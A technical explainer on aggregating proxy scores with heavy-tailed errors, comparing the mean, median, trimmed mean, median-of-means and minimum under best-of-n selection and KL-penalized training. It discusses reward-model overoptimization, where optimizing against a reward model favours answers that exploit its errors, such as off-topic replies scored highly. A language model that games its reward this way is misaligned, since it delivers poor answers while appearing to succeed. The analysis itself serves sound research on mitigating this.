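# Combining proxy scores with heavy-tailed errors: mean, median, trimmed mean, median-of-means and minimum

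## Proxies, their errors and the rules for combining them

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. Exam marks, for example, stand in for learning. In machine learning, the score from a reward model (a model trained on human preferences to grade another model's outputs) stands in for how good an answer is. Every proxy is wrong somewhere, so people often collect several and merge them into one number using a rule called an aggregator.

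The mean is the usual way to combine proxy scores, and it works well when errors are mild because independent errors partly cancel. If each error has the same finite variance, averaging five independent ones cuts the variance to a fifth. But when a few errors are very large, one extreme score can outweigh all the others. Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with outliers, offers several alternatives to the mean. The best choice depends on the errors.

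### One true value, several scores

Write V for the true value of a candidate, meaning how good it really is by the intended goal, and suppose that k proxies score it. The score of proxy i is

U_i = V + X_i

where X_i is the proxy error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the same split for a single reward model. The equation by itself assumes nothing, because X_i is simply whatever remains after one subtracts V from the score. Assumptions enter with claims about how X_i behaves. A common one is that the error does not depend on V, which several of the proofs by Kwa and colleagues require and which, they concede, seems false in practice.

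In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five reward models that score the same answer. In one type of ensemble, the models differed only in the random seed of their pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Such models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two of them scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. The paper also shows a real off-topic reply that had low true quality but received a positive score from one model. In the notation above, V was low and one X_i was large.

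Part of an error may be harmless. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write a judge's score as quality plus an offset plus an error, where the offset is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Adding 2 to every answer's average changes no ranking. Only the part of the error that varies from one answer to the next can put the wrong answer first. (Unequal offsets between the proxies do disturb any rule that sorts their scores, so the proxies need a common scale beforehand.)

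### Optimization as selection

The simplest way to optimize against a score is best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. For a language model, the candidates are n answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues used up to 64 candidates, and Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used up to 12,500. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to raise its score, is more complicated, but the same difficulty already arises in best-of-n, where the arithmetic is easy.

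The winner of a best-of-n draw comes from the top of the score distribution. Its score lies below the u-quantile only if all n candidates' scores do, which happens with probability u^n. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from above the 99th percentile (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *Whether or Where?*). With 1,000 candidates, half come from above the 99.93rd percentile, by the same formula. A flaw confined to the top one per cent of scores can therefore decide most outcomes while hardly changing any measure of average accuracy.

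A score can be high because V is high or because X is high, and selecting for high scores favors both. This is one mechanism behind Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Later writers popularized the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several mechanisms and call this one regressional, meaning that selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. They consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. The effect need not be serious, though. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same variance. A candidate that scores 6 then has an expected V of 3. The score is twice the expected true value, but expected V still rises with the score,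 so more selection still helps.

That last statement does not hold for other errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting candidates with higher and higher scores eventually yields candidates no better than average.

### Tails, and three things that "heavy" can mean

The upper tail of the error consists of extreme overestimates and the lower tail of extreme underestimates. An extreme overestimate can put a poor candidate at the top of a pool of 1,000. With a single proxy, an extreme underestimate only rules out one candidate, which does little harm unless good candidates are scarce.

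An error has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. The exponential distribution is not heavy-tailed by this definition, and neither is the normal distribution, whose tail falls much faster. Heavy tails matter for averaging because, as Kwa and colleagues note, if the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, the likely reason is that one is extreme and the other is ordinary.

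Many heavy tails follow a power law, in which P(X > t) falls like t^(-a) for large t. The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With a = 1.5, doubling t divides the probability by about 2.8, however large t already is. The index also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. The mean of a positive error X equals the integral of P(X > t) over t from 0 to infinity, and the tail's contribution, the integral of t^(-a), is finite only if a is greater than 1. For the mean of X², the integrand falls like t^(1-a), so the variance is finite only if a is greater than 2.

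"Heavy-tailed" covers three situations that writers often don't distinguish. In the first, the tail is heavy but the variance is finite. Examples are the lognormal distribution, which comes from exponentiating a normal variable, and any power law with an index above 2. In the second, the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, which for a power law means an index above 1 and at most 2. In the third, there is no finite mean either. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, which has an index of 1 in both tails. Its mean is undefined because the positive and negative halves both contribute infinitely much. According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, 1,000 data points from this distribution estimate the mean no more accurately than one.

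| Error distribution | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 | Variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | about 1 in 10^23 | less than 1 in 10^2000 | 1 | 0 |
| Lognormal (exponential of a standard normal) | 1 in 94 | 1 in 485,000 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Power law, a = 1.5, starting at 1 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | infinite | 3 |
| Standard Cauchy | 1 in 32 | 1 in 314 | undefined | undefined |

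The last two rows agree at 10 and differ by a factor of three at 100. A few dozen observations would not be enough to tell the two upper tails apart, even though only one of the distributions has a mean.

Selecting the candidate with the highest proxy score can fail even when the errors have finite variance. Gui and colleagues show this for lognormal errors, assuming that the true value is bounded and the errors are independent. As the number of candidates grows, the true value of the winner eventually falls back to the pool's average, just as it does with power-law errors. The variance does affect how well averaging reduces the errors before selection.

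Authors define "heavy-tailed" differently. Some reserve it for infinite variance. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies scores between 0 and 1, which cannot have a power-law tail, and uses "heavy tail" to mean that many candidates are crowded near the top score. Its results do not carry over directly to unbounded errors.

The evidence so far on whether real proxies have heavy tails is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, with one ambiguous case. Gui and colleagues looked for a late decline in quality across public pools of scored answers and found it rarely, and only in code generation. Neither result covers other reward models or other kinds of proxy.

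### Five rules

The definitions of the aggregators use a candidate's five scores sorted from lowest to highest. The score at a given rank is called an order statistic.

The mean adds the scores and divides by five. The median is the third-lowest score. The trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. If it drops one at each end, it averages the middle three. The minimum is the lowest score. Coste and colleagues call optimizing it "worst-case optimization", and they consider it because the combined score won't overestimate as long as at least one member doesn't.

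Suppose candidate A has a true value of 3, but one of its proxy scores is 48. Candidate B is better, with a true value of 5, and its proxy scores have only small errors.

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (V = 3) | 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.4, 48 | 12.0 | 3.1 | 3.13 | 2.6 |
| B (V = 5) | 4.5, 4.8, 5.1, 5.3, 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.07 | 4.5 |

The mean ranks A first by a wide margin. The other three rules rank B first, and their results would not change if the 48 were 48,000.

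The remaining rule, median-of-means, splits the readings into blocks of roughly equal size, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019, *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*). An extreme reading distorts only its own block's average, which has little effect on the median as long as most blocks are sound. Five scores are too few for this rule, since even three blocks of two require six readings. It suits settings where each candidate gets many readings, for instance from repeated runs of the same judge.

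The trimmed mean and median-of-means are intermediate rules between the mean and the median. With five scores, trimming none gives the mean, and trimming two from each end gives the median. Median-of-means gives the mean if all the scores are in one block, and the median if each score has its own block. Choosing between these rules partly means deciding how far to move from the mean towards the median. The minimum is outside this range. It is a deliberately pessimistic rule that does not estimate the centre of the scores.

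### What the choice depends on

The table makes the minimum look better than it is, because its one extreme error is an overestimate. If B's 5.8 were −40 instead, B's median and trimmed mean would both be 4.8, and both rules would still rank B above A. B's minimum would be −40, so that rule would now rank A above B. An extreme underestimate from any one of the five proxies can cause a good candidate to be rejected in this way. The choice of aggregator therefore depends partly on whether the upper tail, the lower tail or both are heavy.

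It also depends on whether the proxies make their extreme errors on the same candidates. If three of the five proxies gave A a score of 48, the median would also be 48, and only the minimum would still reject A. If all five did, no rule based only on the scores could help. Eisenstein and colleagues show such a case, in which every reward model in the ensemble gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the user. Extreme errors that several proxies make on the same candidate form a shared tail, and when they occur, five proxies may be little better than one.

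A running example allows a numerical comparison of the rules. Five proxies score each of 1,000 candidates, and the candidate with the highest aggregated score wins. The errors are independent across proxies and candidates, and independent of the true values. Each error exceeds t with probability t^(-1.5) for t ≥ 1. This distribution, the third row of the table of distributions, has a mean of 3 and infinite variance. Every error is at least 1, so every proxy always overestimates, but a constant overestimate does not change the ranking. The example favours the robust rules because only the upper tail is heavy and the proxies share no heavy-tailed error.

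With just one of these proxies, the largest error among the 1,000 candidates is on the order of 1,000^(1/1.5), or 100, because one candidate in a thousand exceeds that level. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives the median of such a maximum as roughly (n / ln 2)^(1/a), which is about 128 here. The paper states this formula for an index a above 2, but the derivation does not need that restriction. If the error were normal with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, a bound by Afrin and Shihab would limit the winner's expected overstatement to the square root of 2 ln n, about 3.7. Doubling the pool to 2,000 candidates raises that limit only to 3.9, while the typical largest power-law error grows by nearly 60 per cent.

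The harm done by an error of 100 depends on the spread of the true values, which the example doesn't specify. If they range over thousands, the error does little harm. If they differ by only a few units, the candidate with the largest error will usually win, and its true value will be close to that of a candidate picked at random.

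## Why averaging fails when errors have infinite variance

Averaging helps because it reduces variance. If k independent errors each have variance σ², their sum has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides the variance by k², so the mean has variance σ²/k. The typical error of the mean is the square root of that, σ/√k, so halving it takes four times as many proxies. This rate holds for independent errors from any distribution with finite variance.

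When a power-law error has a tail index of 2 or less, σ² is infinite and the calculation no longer applies. The mean may still improve as proxies are added, but more slowly, at a rate that depends on the tail index.

### One large error behind each large average

Suppose two errors from the running example add up to 100. Each error has density 1.5 · t^(-2.5), so a split of 99 and 1 is about 3,200 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50. If two standard normal errors add up to 6, by contrast, an even split of 3 and 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as 6 and 0. Probabilists call the heavy-tailed pattern the principle of a single big jump. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) contrasts it with the light-tailed pattern, in which both terms contribute equally.

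The principle gives the tail of the mean. For large s, the sum of k errors exceeds s about as often as the largest of them does. The largest stays below s only if all k errors do, so, as in the derivation in *Laplace's first law of errors applied to diffusive motion* (2024),

P(largest > s) = 1 − (1 − s^(-a))^k ≈ k · s^(-a).

The mean exceeds t when the sum exceeds kt. Putting s = kt gives

P(mean of k errors > t) ≈ k · (kt)^(-a) = k^(1-a) · t^(-a).

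Averaging multiplies the tail probability by a constant but leaves the exponent on t, the tail index a, unchanged. With five proxies and a = 1.5, the constant is 5^(-0.5), or about 0.45. The mean error then exceeds 100 for about one candidate in 2,200, compared with one in 1,000 for a single proxy. This usually happens because one proxy has an error of about 500. Such an error is rare, but it can come from any of the five proxies.

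The formula ignores the other errors, so it is accurate only for large t. In the running example, the other four errors add 2.4 to the mean on average, but they add roughly the same amount for every candidate. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) compares the approximation with simulated sums of power-law variables and finds it reliable even for sums of many terms, down to values near the peak of the distribution.

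The formula does not require infinite variance. With a = 3, the variance is finite and the typical error of the mean shrinks like k^(-1/2), but the far tail is still a power law with index 3. This matters because best-of-n selection picks candidates from that tail.

### How many proxies it takes

The same reasoning gives the typical size of the mean's error. Among k errors, the largest is around k^(1/a), because about one error in k exceeds that level. When a is between 1 and 2, this single error is of the same order as the fluctuation of the whole sum. Dividing by k shows that the mean typically differs from the errors' long-run average (3 in the running example) by about k^(1/a − 1).

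A more careful derivation uses the characteristic function, which is the average of e^(iωX). *Extremes and Records* (2019) shows that for a symmetric error with infinite variance, the logarithm of this function near ω = 0 is −c|ω|^a. Adding k independent errors multiplies the logarithm by k, and dividing their sum by k^(1/a) cancels that factor. The spread of the sum therefore grows as k^(1/a), compared with √k for errors with finite variance. The result also holds for asymmetric errors after subtracting their mean. *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean* (2014) gives the formal condition, which covers the Pareto, Student t and Fréchet distributions.

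When a is between 1 and 2, halving the typical error takes 2^(a/(a−1)) times as many proxies. The table also gives, to leading order, the largest error to expect in a pool of 1,000 candidates when errors exceed t with probability t^(-a).

| Tail index a | Increase in proxies that halves the typical error | Largest error, one proxy | Largest error, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 times | 10 | 3.4 |
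| 1.5 | 8 times | 100 | 58 |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 251 | 182 |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 534 | 461 |
| 1 | no increase is enough | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For Cauchy errors, the result in the last row is exact. Any weighted average of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, as *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups* (2020) points out, so weighting some proxies more than others does not help either. When the index is below 1, averaging makes the estimate worse because the spread of the mean grows with the number of terms. *Levy Flight Superdiffusion* (2008) gives the same k^(1/a − 1) rule for this case.

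### The winner's error

With one proxy, the largest error in the running example was about n^(1/a) = 100, the level that one candidate in n exceeds. For the mean of k proxies, solving n · k^(1-a) · t^(-a) = 1 gives

t = n^(1/a) · k^(1/a − 1),

or about 58 for five proxies. A more direct way to get the same number is to count the individual errors. The pool contains 5,000 of them, the largest is about 292, and averaging divides it by five. By the median formula in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, the earlier figure of 128 falls in the same ratio, to 75.

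Averaging in four extra proxies helps little. Five proxies scoring 2,236 candidates leave the winner with about the same error as one proxy scoring 1,000, so a pool slightly more than twice as large requires 11 times as many scores. Reducing the winner's error to about 10 in a pool of 1,000 would take 1,000 proxies. To keep that error constant as the pool size n grows, the number of proxies k must grow like n^(1/(a−1)), which is n² here.

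For normal errors with a variance of 1, averaging five proxies lowers the earlier bound on the winner's expected error from 3.7 to 1.7. Increasing the pool to 10,000 candidates raises that bound only to 1.9, but in the running example it raises the figure of 58 to 271.

Some heavy tails lie between these cases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors whose chance of exceeding t falls like e^(−t^θ), with θ below 1. The largest of n such errors grows like (ln n)^(1/θ). With θ = 0.5, increasing the pool from 1,000 to 10,000 errors raises this value from about 48 to 85, or about 1.8-fold. The largest error in the running example grows 4.6-fold over the same range.

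### What selection does to the true value

Large errors among the top-scoring candidates do harm only if they lead to selecting candidates with less true value. Kwa and colleagues represent selection as keeping every candidate whose score U is at least a threshold t, then raising t.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors and has three conditions besides the independence of V and X:

- V has a finite mean.
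- X is subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 for two independent copies of X. This is the single-big-jump rule for two terms.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0.

If X has an index of 1.5, a power-law V meets the third condition when its index is above 2.5. When all the conditions hold, the expected true value of the selected candidates, E[V | U ≥ t], tends to E[V], the average of the whole pool. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", which overstates the result, since the selected candidates end up no worse on average than random picks.

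When errors are heavy-tailed, a five-point lead in V barely raises a candidate's chance of passing a high threshold. With a threshold of 100 in the running example, a candidate with V = 0 needs an error of at least 100, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. A candidate with V = 5 needs an error of at least 95, which has a chance of 1 in 926, only 8 per cent higher. At a threshold of 1,000, the better candidate's advantage is below 1 per cent. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 10, the same five-point lead raises the chance of passing by a factor of more than 10^16. Without the third condition, averaging could still work because a few candidates might have enormous V.

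The theorem still applies after averaging. The mean of five power-law errors is subexponential with the same index, so the same values of V meet the theorem's conditions and the limit is the same.

Theorem 6 covers the favorable case, in which E[V | U ≥ t] grows without bound as t increases. It assumes that V and X are again independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that the error's tail falls so fast that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0, as it does for normal errors.

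Exponential errors meet the conditions of neither theorem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out this case for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection becomes stricter, expected V rises and then levels off. They call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection stops helping but does no harm.

With power-law errors they found a strong version, in which score and true value become negatively correlated among the top candidates. The reason is that a power-law error known to exceed x has an average of x · a/(a−1), so the further it has to reach, the further it tends to overshoot. A poor candidate needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and on average it ends up with a higher score than a good candidate that also passed. In one of their calculations the error had a tail index of 2.5 and a standard deviation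 only 1/256 of the true value's. The overall correlation between score and true value was above 0.99999. Expected V still rose at first, then fell sharply and returned to the pool's average. (Their exponent β describes the density and equals a + 1. They need a above 2, because a correlation requires finite variance.)

When V also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If V has the heavier tail (the smaller index), El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among top candidates tends to 1, and selecting on the score works very well. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative, though possibly only after extreme selection. In their example with an index of 2.5 for the error and 6 for V, the decline began at around the top one in four million, far beyond the reach of a best-of-1,000 draw. Averaging can delay the decline, but it cannot change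 which tail is heavier.

### Why a KL penalty does not help

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an original Q, it is the sum of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs x. Training maximizes E[U] − β · KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

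Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. For any target M and any positive budget ε, some distribution P has a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε. The theorem does not assume independence.

The proof moves a small amount of probability to very high scores. If scores follow the running example's error distribution, those above 10,000 have a probability of one in a million and an average of 30,000. Raising that probability to one in a thousand raises the mean score by about 30, with a KL divergence of about 0.006 from the original distribution. Raising the probability of scores above a million from one in a billion to one in 100,000 raises the mean by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.00008. The increase in the mean is roughly the new probability times the size of the scores, so it stays constant if the probability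 shrinks in proportion as the size grows. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. This logarithm grows too slowly to offset the shrinking probability, so the divergence falls toward zero.

With the mean of five proxies, scores above 10,000 are initially 2.2 times rarer. The first of these shifts then carries a penalty of 0.007, because the change in rarity affects the penalty only through its logarithm.

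Theorem 3 extends the argument to language models scored only on their finished text. If the true value V has a light tail, the model's expected score can go to infinity while its KL divergence from the original model goes to zero and its expected true value ends up no higher than the original model's.

Under Theorem 4, if V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the expected true value of the optimal model goes to infinity as β falls to 0. The theorem's formal wording omits independence, but Kwa and colleagues require it elsewhere in the paper. The optimal model multiplies the probability of each output by a weight proportional to e^(U/β). When V and X are independent, this factors into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), so the model favors outputs with higher V regardless of the error. The weights must have a finite average for every β, which is true of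 normal errors but not of exponential ones.

These theorems show that bad low-KL solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the divergence grow during training, which could still raise V. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a small language model. They made the reward heavy-tailed by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed while the training score generally kept rising. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so it would not change the winner of any best-of-n draw, but it does change training that responds to average scores.

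Zhang and colleagues had better results with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large ratios P(x)/Q(x) more heavily than KL does. At order r it equals log(Σ P(x)^r · Q(x)^(1−r)) / (r − 1), and KL is the limit as r approaches 1. For orders 2 to 10, the stand-in's score typically rose and levelled off. Their guarantee covers tails like e^(−t^θ), not power laws. For a power law, moving a little probability far out still barely increases the penalty unless r is at least a/(a−1), which is 3 in the running example. Order 2, which is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, is therefore too low in that example. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends a chi-squared penalty and supports it with proofs and experiments, but that penalty limits the average score only if the score's variance is finite. Other recent guarantees for KL-penalized learning assume light-tailed noise, and *Online KL-Regularized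 Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) lists heavy tails as future work.

Best-of-n cannot do the same, because it multiplies an output's probability by at most n. The output it selects has a large error, but the size of the pool limits that error.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Most of these theorems assume that V and X are independent. Kwa and colleagues measured tails that looked light, and they use dependence to explain why earlier experiments still found that quality fell under optimization against small reward models.

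They also show that the favorable result is fragile. Suppose V is standard normal and the error X is normal with a variance of 4, independent of V. Selecting for higher proxy scores then raises expected V without limit. If the error is removed from every candidate whose V lies outside the range −1 to 1, the proxy becomes more accurate, but expected V stops growing. Very high scores now come almost entirely from candidates inside that range, because those with higher V have lost the positive errors that had helped them reach such scores.

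El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which V is never positive and −V is exponentially distributed. Every candidate's error has a mean of zero and the same finite variance. Only the tail index varies, from 4 for the best candidates towards 3 for the worst. As selection becomes stricter, expected V falls without limit. Averaging several such proxies would not change any candidate's tail index.

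The same paper has a less artificial example, a simulated recommender system that underestimates how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the system's performance measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal. The algorithm that did best on this measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. This is a toy model with hand-picked settings, but nobody built in a heavy tail, and the error distribution still looked heavy-tailed.

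Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that V and X are independent in two solvable cases. When V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, selection still raises V without limit, and the covariance changes only the rate. If V has variance 4 and X has variance 1, expected V grows by 0.8 for each point the threshold rises when the covariance is 0, and by 0.71 when it is 1.

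In their other case V is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and the error is largest when V is near zero:

P(X > x | V) = e^(−V · ((x/η)^a − 1)) for x ≥ η.

Averaged over V, this error has an ordinary power-law tail with index a, starting at η. (The paper's b is a + 1.) But among candidates with X > m, V is exponential with mean (η/m)^a, so expected V approaches 0, its lowest possible value, as the threshold m rises. It falls faster when a is larger, which means a lighter tail does more harm. With η = 1 and m = 100, expected V is about 0.001 for a = 1.5 and about 0.000001 for a = 3.

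That comparison holds the threshold fixed, but in best-of-n the threshold depends on the errors. The share of candidates with X > m is also (η/m)^a, so the top one in 1,000 has an expected V of about 0.001, to leading order, whatever the index is. For a fixed pool size, a lighter tail therefore makes no difference to leading order. The damage comes from the link between large errors and low V.

Averaging would help little with such proxies, because a V close to zero inflates all five errors at once, even if they are independent given V. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how strong this kind of dependence can be while the single-big-jump principle still holds.

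### When averaging provably works

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies as a remedy, partly because of its "natural variance reduction". In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for a language model trained optimally on the mean of k reward models with a KL penalty. As k grows, the model's expected true reward approaches what training on the true reward would have achieved, and the gap shrinks like k^(-1/2).

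The result is consistent with those of Kwa and colleagues because its assumptions exclude their case. The proof bounds the gap by a constant times the root-mean-square error of the averaged reward. That error shrinks like k^(-1/2), by the variance calculation for independent errors.

If the true reward and every proxy stay within fixed limits, the errors have finite variance. With the running example's errors, however, the root-mean-square error is infinite for every k, so the bound is uninformative.

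The reward models must be unbiased, meaning that their scores for each answer average out to the true reward. If every model overrates long answers by 2 points on average, the mean score for those answers converges to the true reward plus 2 as one adds models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list systematic bias as a limitation and leave it for future work.

The models must be independent draws from one distribution, for instance from separate training runs. Reward models that start from the same base model or learn from the same preference data share mistakes. One can treat these shared mistakes as a bias that increasing k does not reduce.

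Under a KL penalty of strength λ (the β of Kwa and colleagues), an error X multiplies an answer's weight by e^(X/λ). With λ = 10, an error of 100 in a single proxy multiplies the weight by about 22,000. If only one of five proxies makes that error, the mean is off by 20 and the factor is 7.4. Averaging is therefore very effective against one error of known size, but not against a heavy tail. Dividing X by five is equivalent to multiplying λ by five, and the expected value of e^(X/λ) is infinite for every λ when X has a heavy tail.

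Boundedness protects less in practice than the theorem suggests. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers labeled with which one people preferred, but not by how much. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the gap between a learned reward and the true one can then grow without limit, even when the model fits the comparisons perfectly.

### Bounded scores

Real scores are bounded, so strictly speaking their errors cannot be heavy-tailed. A judge who grades from 1 to 10 cannot be wrong by 100, and a reward model that takes texts of limited length has a highest score because it has finitely many possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues accept this and call an error "effectively heavy-tailed" if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

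How large a cap on the errors must be before it stops mattering depends on the size of the pool and the number of proxies. Suppose errors in the running example cannot exceed a cap B. With one proxy and 1,000 candidates, the largest error is about 100, so a cap of 10,000 almost never matters. The cap makes the variance finite, but the mean will not improve at the k^(-1/2) rate until errors near the cap appear regularly among the k proxies. This takes about B^a proxies, which is a million for a cap of 10,000 and about 1,000 even for a cap of 100.

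A cap on the errors does help if it is well below the level that selection reaches. With B = 50, a single proxy will probably give at least one of the 1,000 candidates the maximum error of 50. When five proxies are averaged, about 14 candidates have one capped error, which adds 10 to their mean. The chance that any candidate has two, which would add 20, is only about 8 per cent. The cap limits how far one proxy can outweigh the other four, and averaging cuts that proxy's contribution by the full factor of five.

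Even then, the cap has to be small compared with the differences in true value. If the best candidates differ by half a point on a 10-point scale, one judge who gives a 10 instead of a 6 raises the mean of five scores by 0.8 and can change the winner.

The bound also has to apply to each proxy score before averaging, so that it limits how far one score can pull the result. Passing a single unbounded score, or the average of five, through an S-shaped curve puts it between 0 and 1 but leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so the same candidate wins a best-of-n draw. Bounding each score has a drawback if the true value is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, where clipping the rewards would remove the incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

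## Putting proxies on one scale and measuring their tails

In the running example, all five proxies use the units of the true value, and their errors have a tail index of 1.5 by assumption. Real proxies have neither a common unit nor a known tail index. They have to be put on one scale before their tails are measured, partly because an arbitrary constant added to the scores can make a heavy tail look light.

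### Reward models have no natural zero

For reward models trained on preference pairs, the usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, it puts the probability that people prefer the second at

P(2 preferred to 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₂ − r₁))).

A lead of 1 point gives a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points gives 95 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both rewards leaves it unchanged, and both versions fit the training data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a model can add any constant C(x) to its rewards for all answers to prompt x, and that the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. If several models have different constants, the median and minimum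 of their rewards become meaningless.

Suppose three models score two answers, A and B. B is better, but model 3 overrates A. The last two rows of the table add 5 to all of model 1's scores and subtract 5 from all of model 2's.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common zero | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.07 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| B, common zero | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
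| A, with offsets | 6.0 | −3.8 | 4.0 | 2.07 | 4.0 | −3.8 |
| B, with offsets | 7.0 | −2.9 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | −2.9 |

With a common zero, the median and the minimum both rank B first. With the offsets, model 3's score is always between the other two, so the median is always model 3's score and ranks A first. The minimum is always model 2's score, which happens to give the right ranking, but subtracting 10 from model 3's scores would make the minimum rank A first too. The mean ranks A first with or without the offsets because of model 3's error.

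Eisenstein and colleagues remove the freedom during training by adding a penalty of η · (r⁺ + r⁻)² for each pair, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers and η is a positive weight. Adding a constant C to both rewards raises their sum by 2C but doesn't change the preference probability, so only the penalty determines C. If the preferred answer leads by 3 in a single pair, the rewards end up at 1.5 and −1.5. The weight η should be small because a network shares its parameters across all answers, and a strong penalty could also distort the differences between rewards.

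Zero then means "halfway between a typical pair in the training data". Two models that learned from answers of different quality will still disagree about where that is. In best-of-n selection there is a simpler remedy that needs no retraining: subtract from each model's scores the median of its scores over the same pool. Every answer to the prompt carries the same constant, so it drops out. (The result no longer shows whether the whole pool is good or bad, which matters if "none of these" is an option.)

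Models trained on absolute labels, such as toxicity ratings of single texts, have no free constant, and Eisenstein and colleagues combine their scores without adjustment. But a probability between 0 and 1 and a grade between 1 and 10 still need to be put on a common scale.

### Matching the spread

Scores are usually put on a common scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. When the scores have heavy tails, both numbers depend on a few extreme values. In *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), 10,000 draws from a power law with index 1.5 included values around 400, while 10,000 normal draws spanned less than 10.

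Suppose the true values in the running example vary so little that a proxy's scores are mostly error. If the largest of the 1,000 errors is 100, the standard deviation is about 5. If it is 500, as happens in roughly one pool in 12, the standard deviation is about 16. One candidate can therefore make the units of two equally good proxies differ threefold. In the second case, 97 per cent of the standardized scores lie between −0.13 and 0.42, so the proxy hardly affects the comparison of ordinary candidates, while the extreme candidate still scores about 30. Larger pools do not help, because the standard deviation grows like n^(1/a − 1/2), so here it doubles when the pool becomes 64 times as large.

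The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are much steadier than the mean and standard deviation. The MAD is the median of the scores' distances from their median. For the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 97, and the MAD is 1. The mean of the same scores is 22 and their standard deviation is 44. Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data are normal. In the running example, the MAD is about 0.46 whether the largest error is 100 or 500.

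Robust scaling puts ordinary scores on a common scale but leaves extreme ones extreme. In the five-score example, ordinary standardization turns the 100 into 1.8, while robust standardization turns it into 65. Robust scaling may therefore make an average of the scores worse, and it is better suited to aggregators that limit the influence of extremes.

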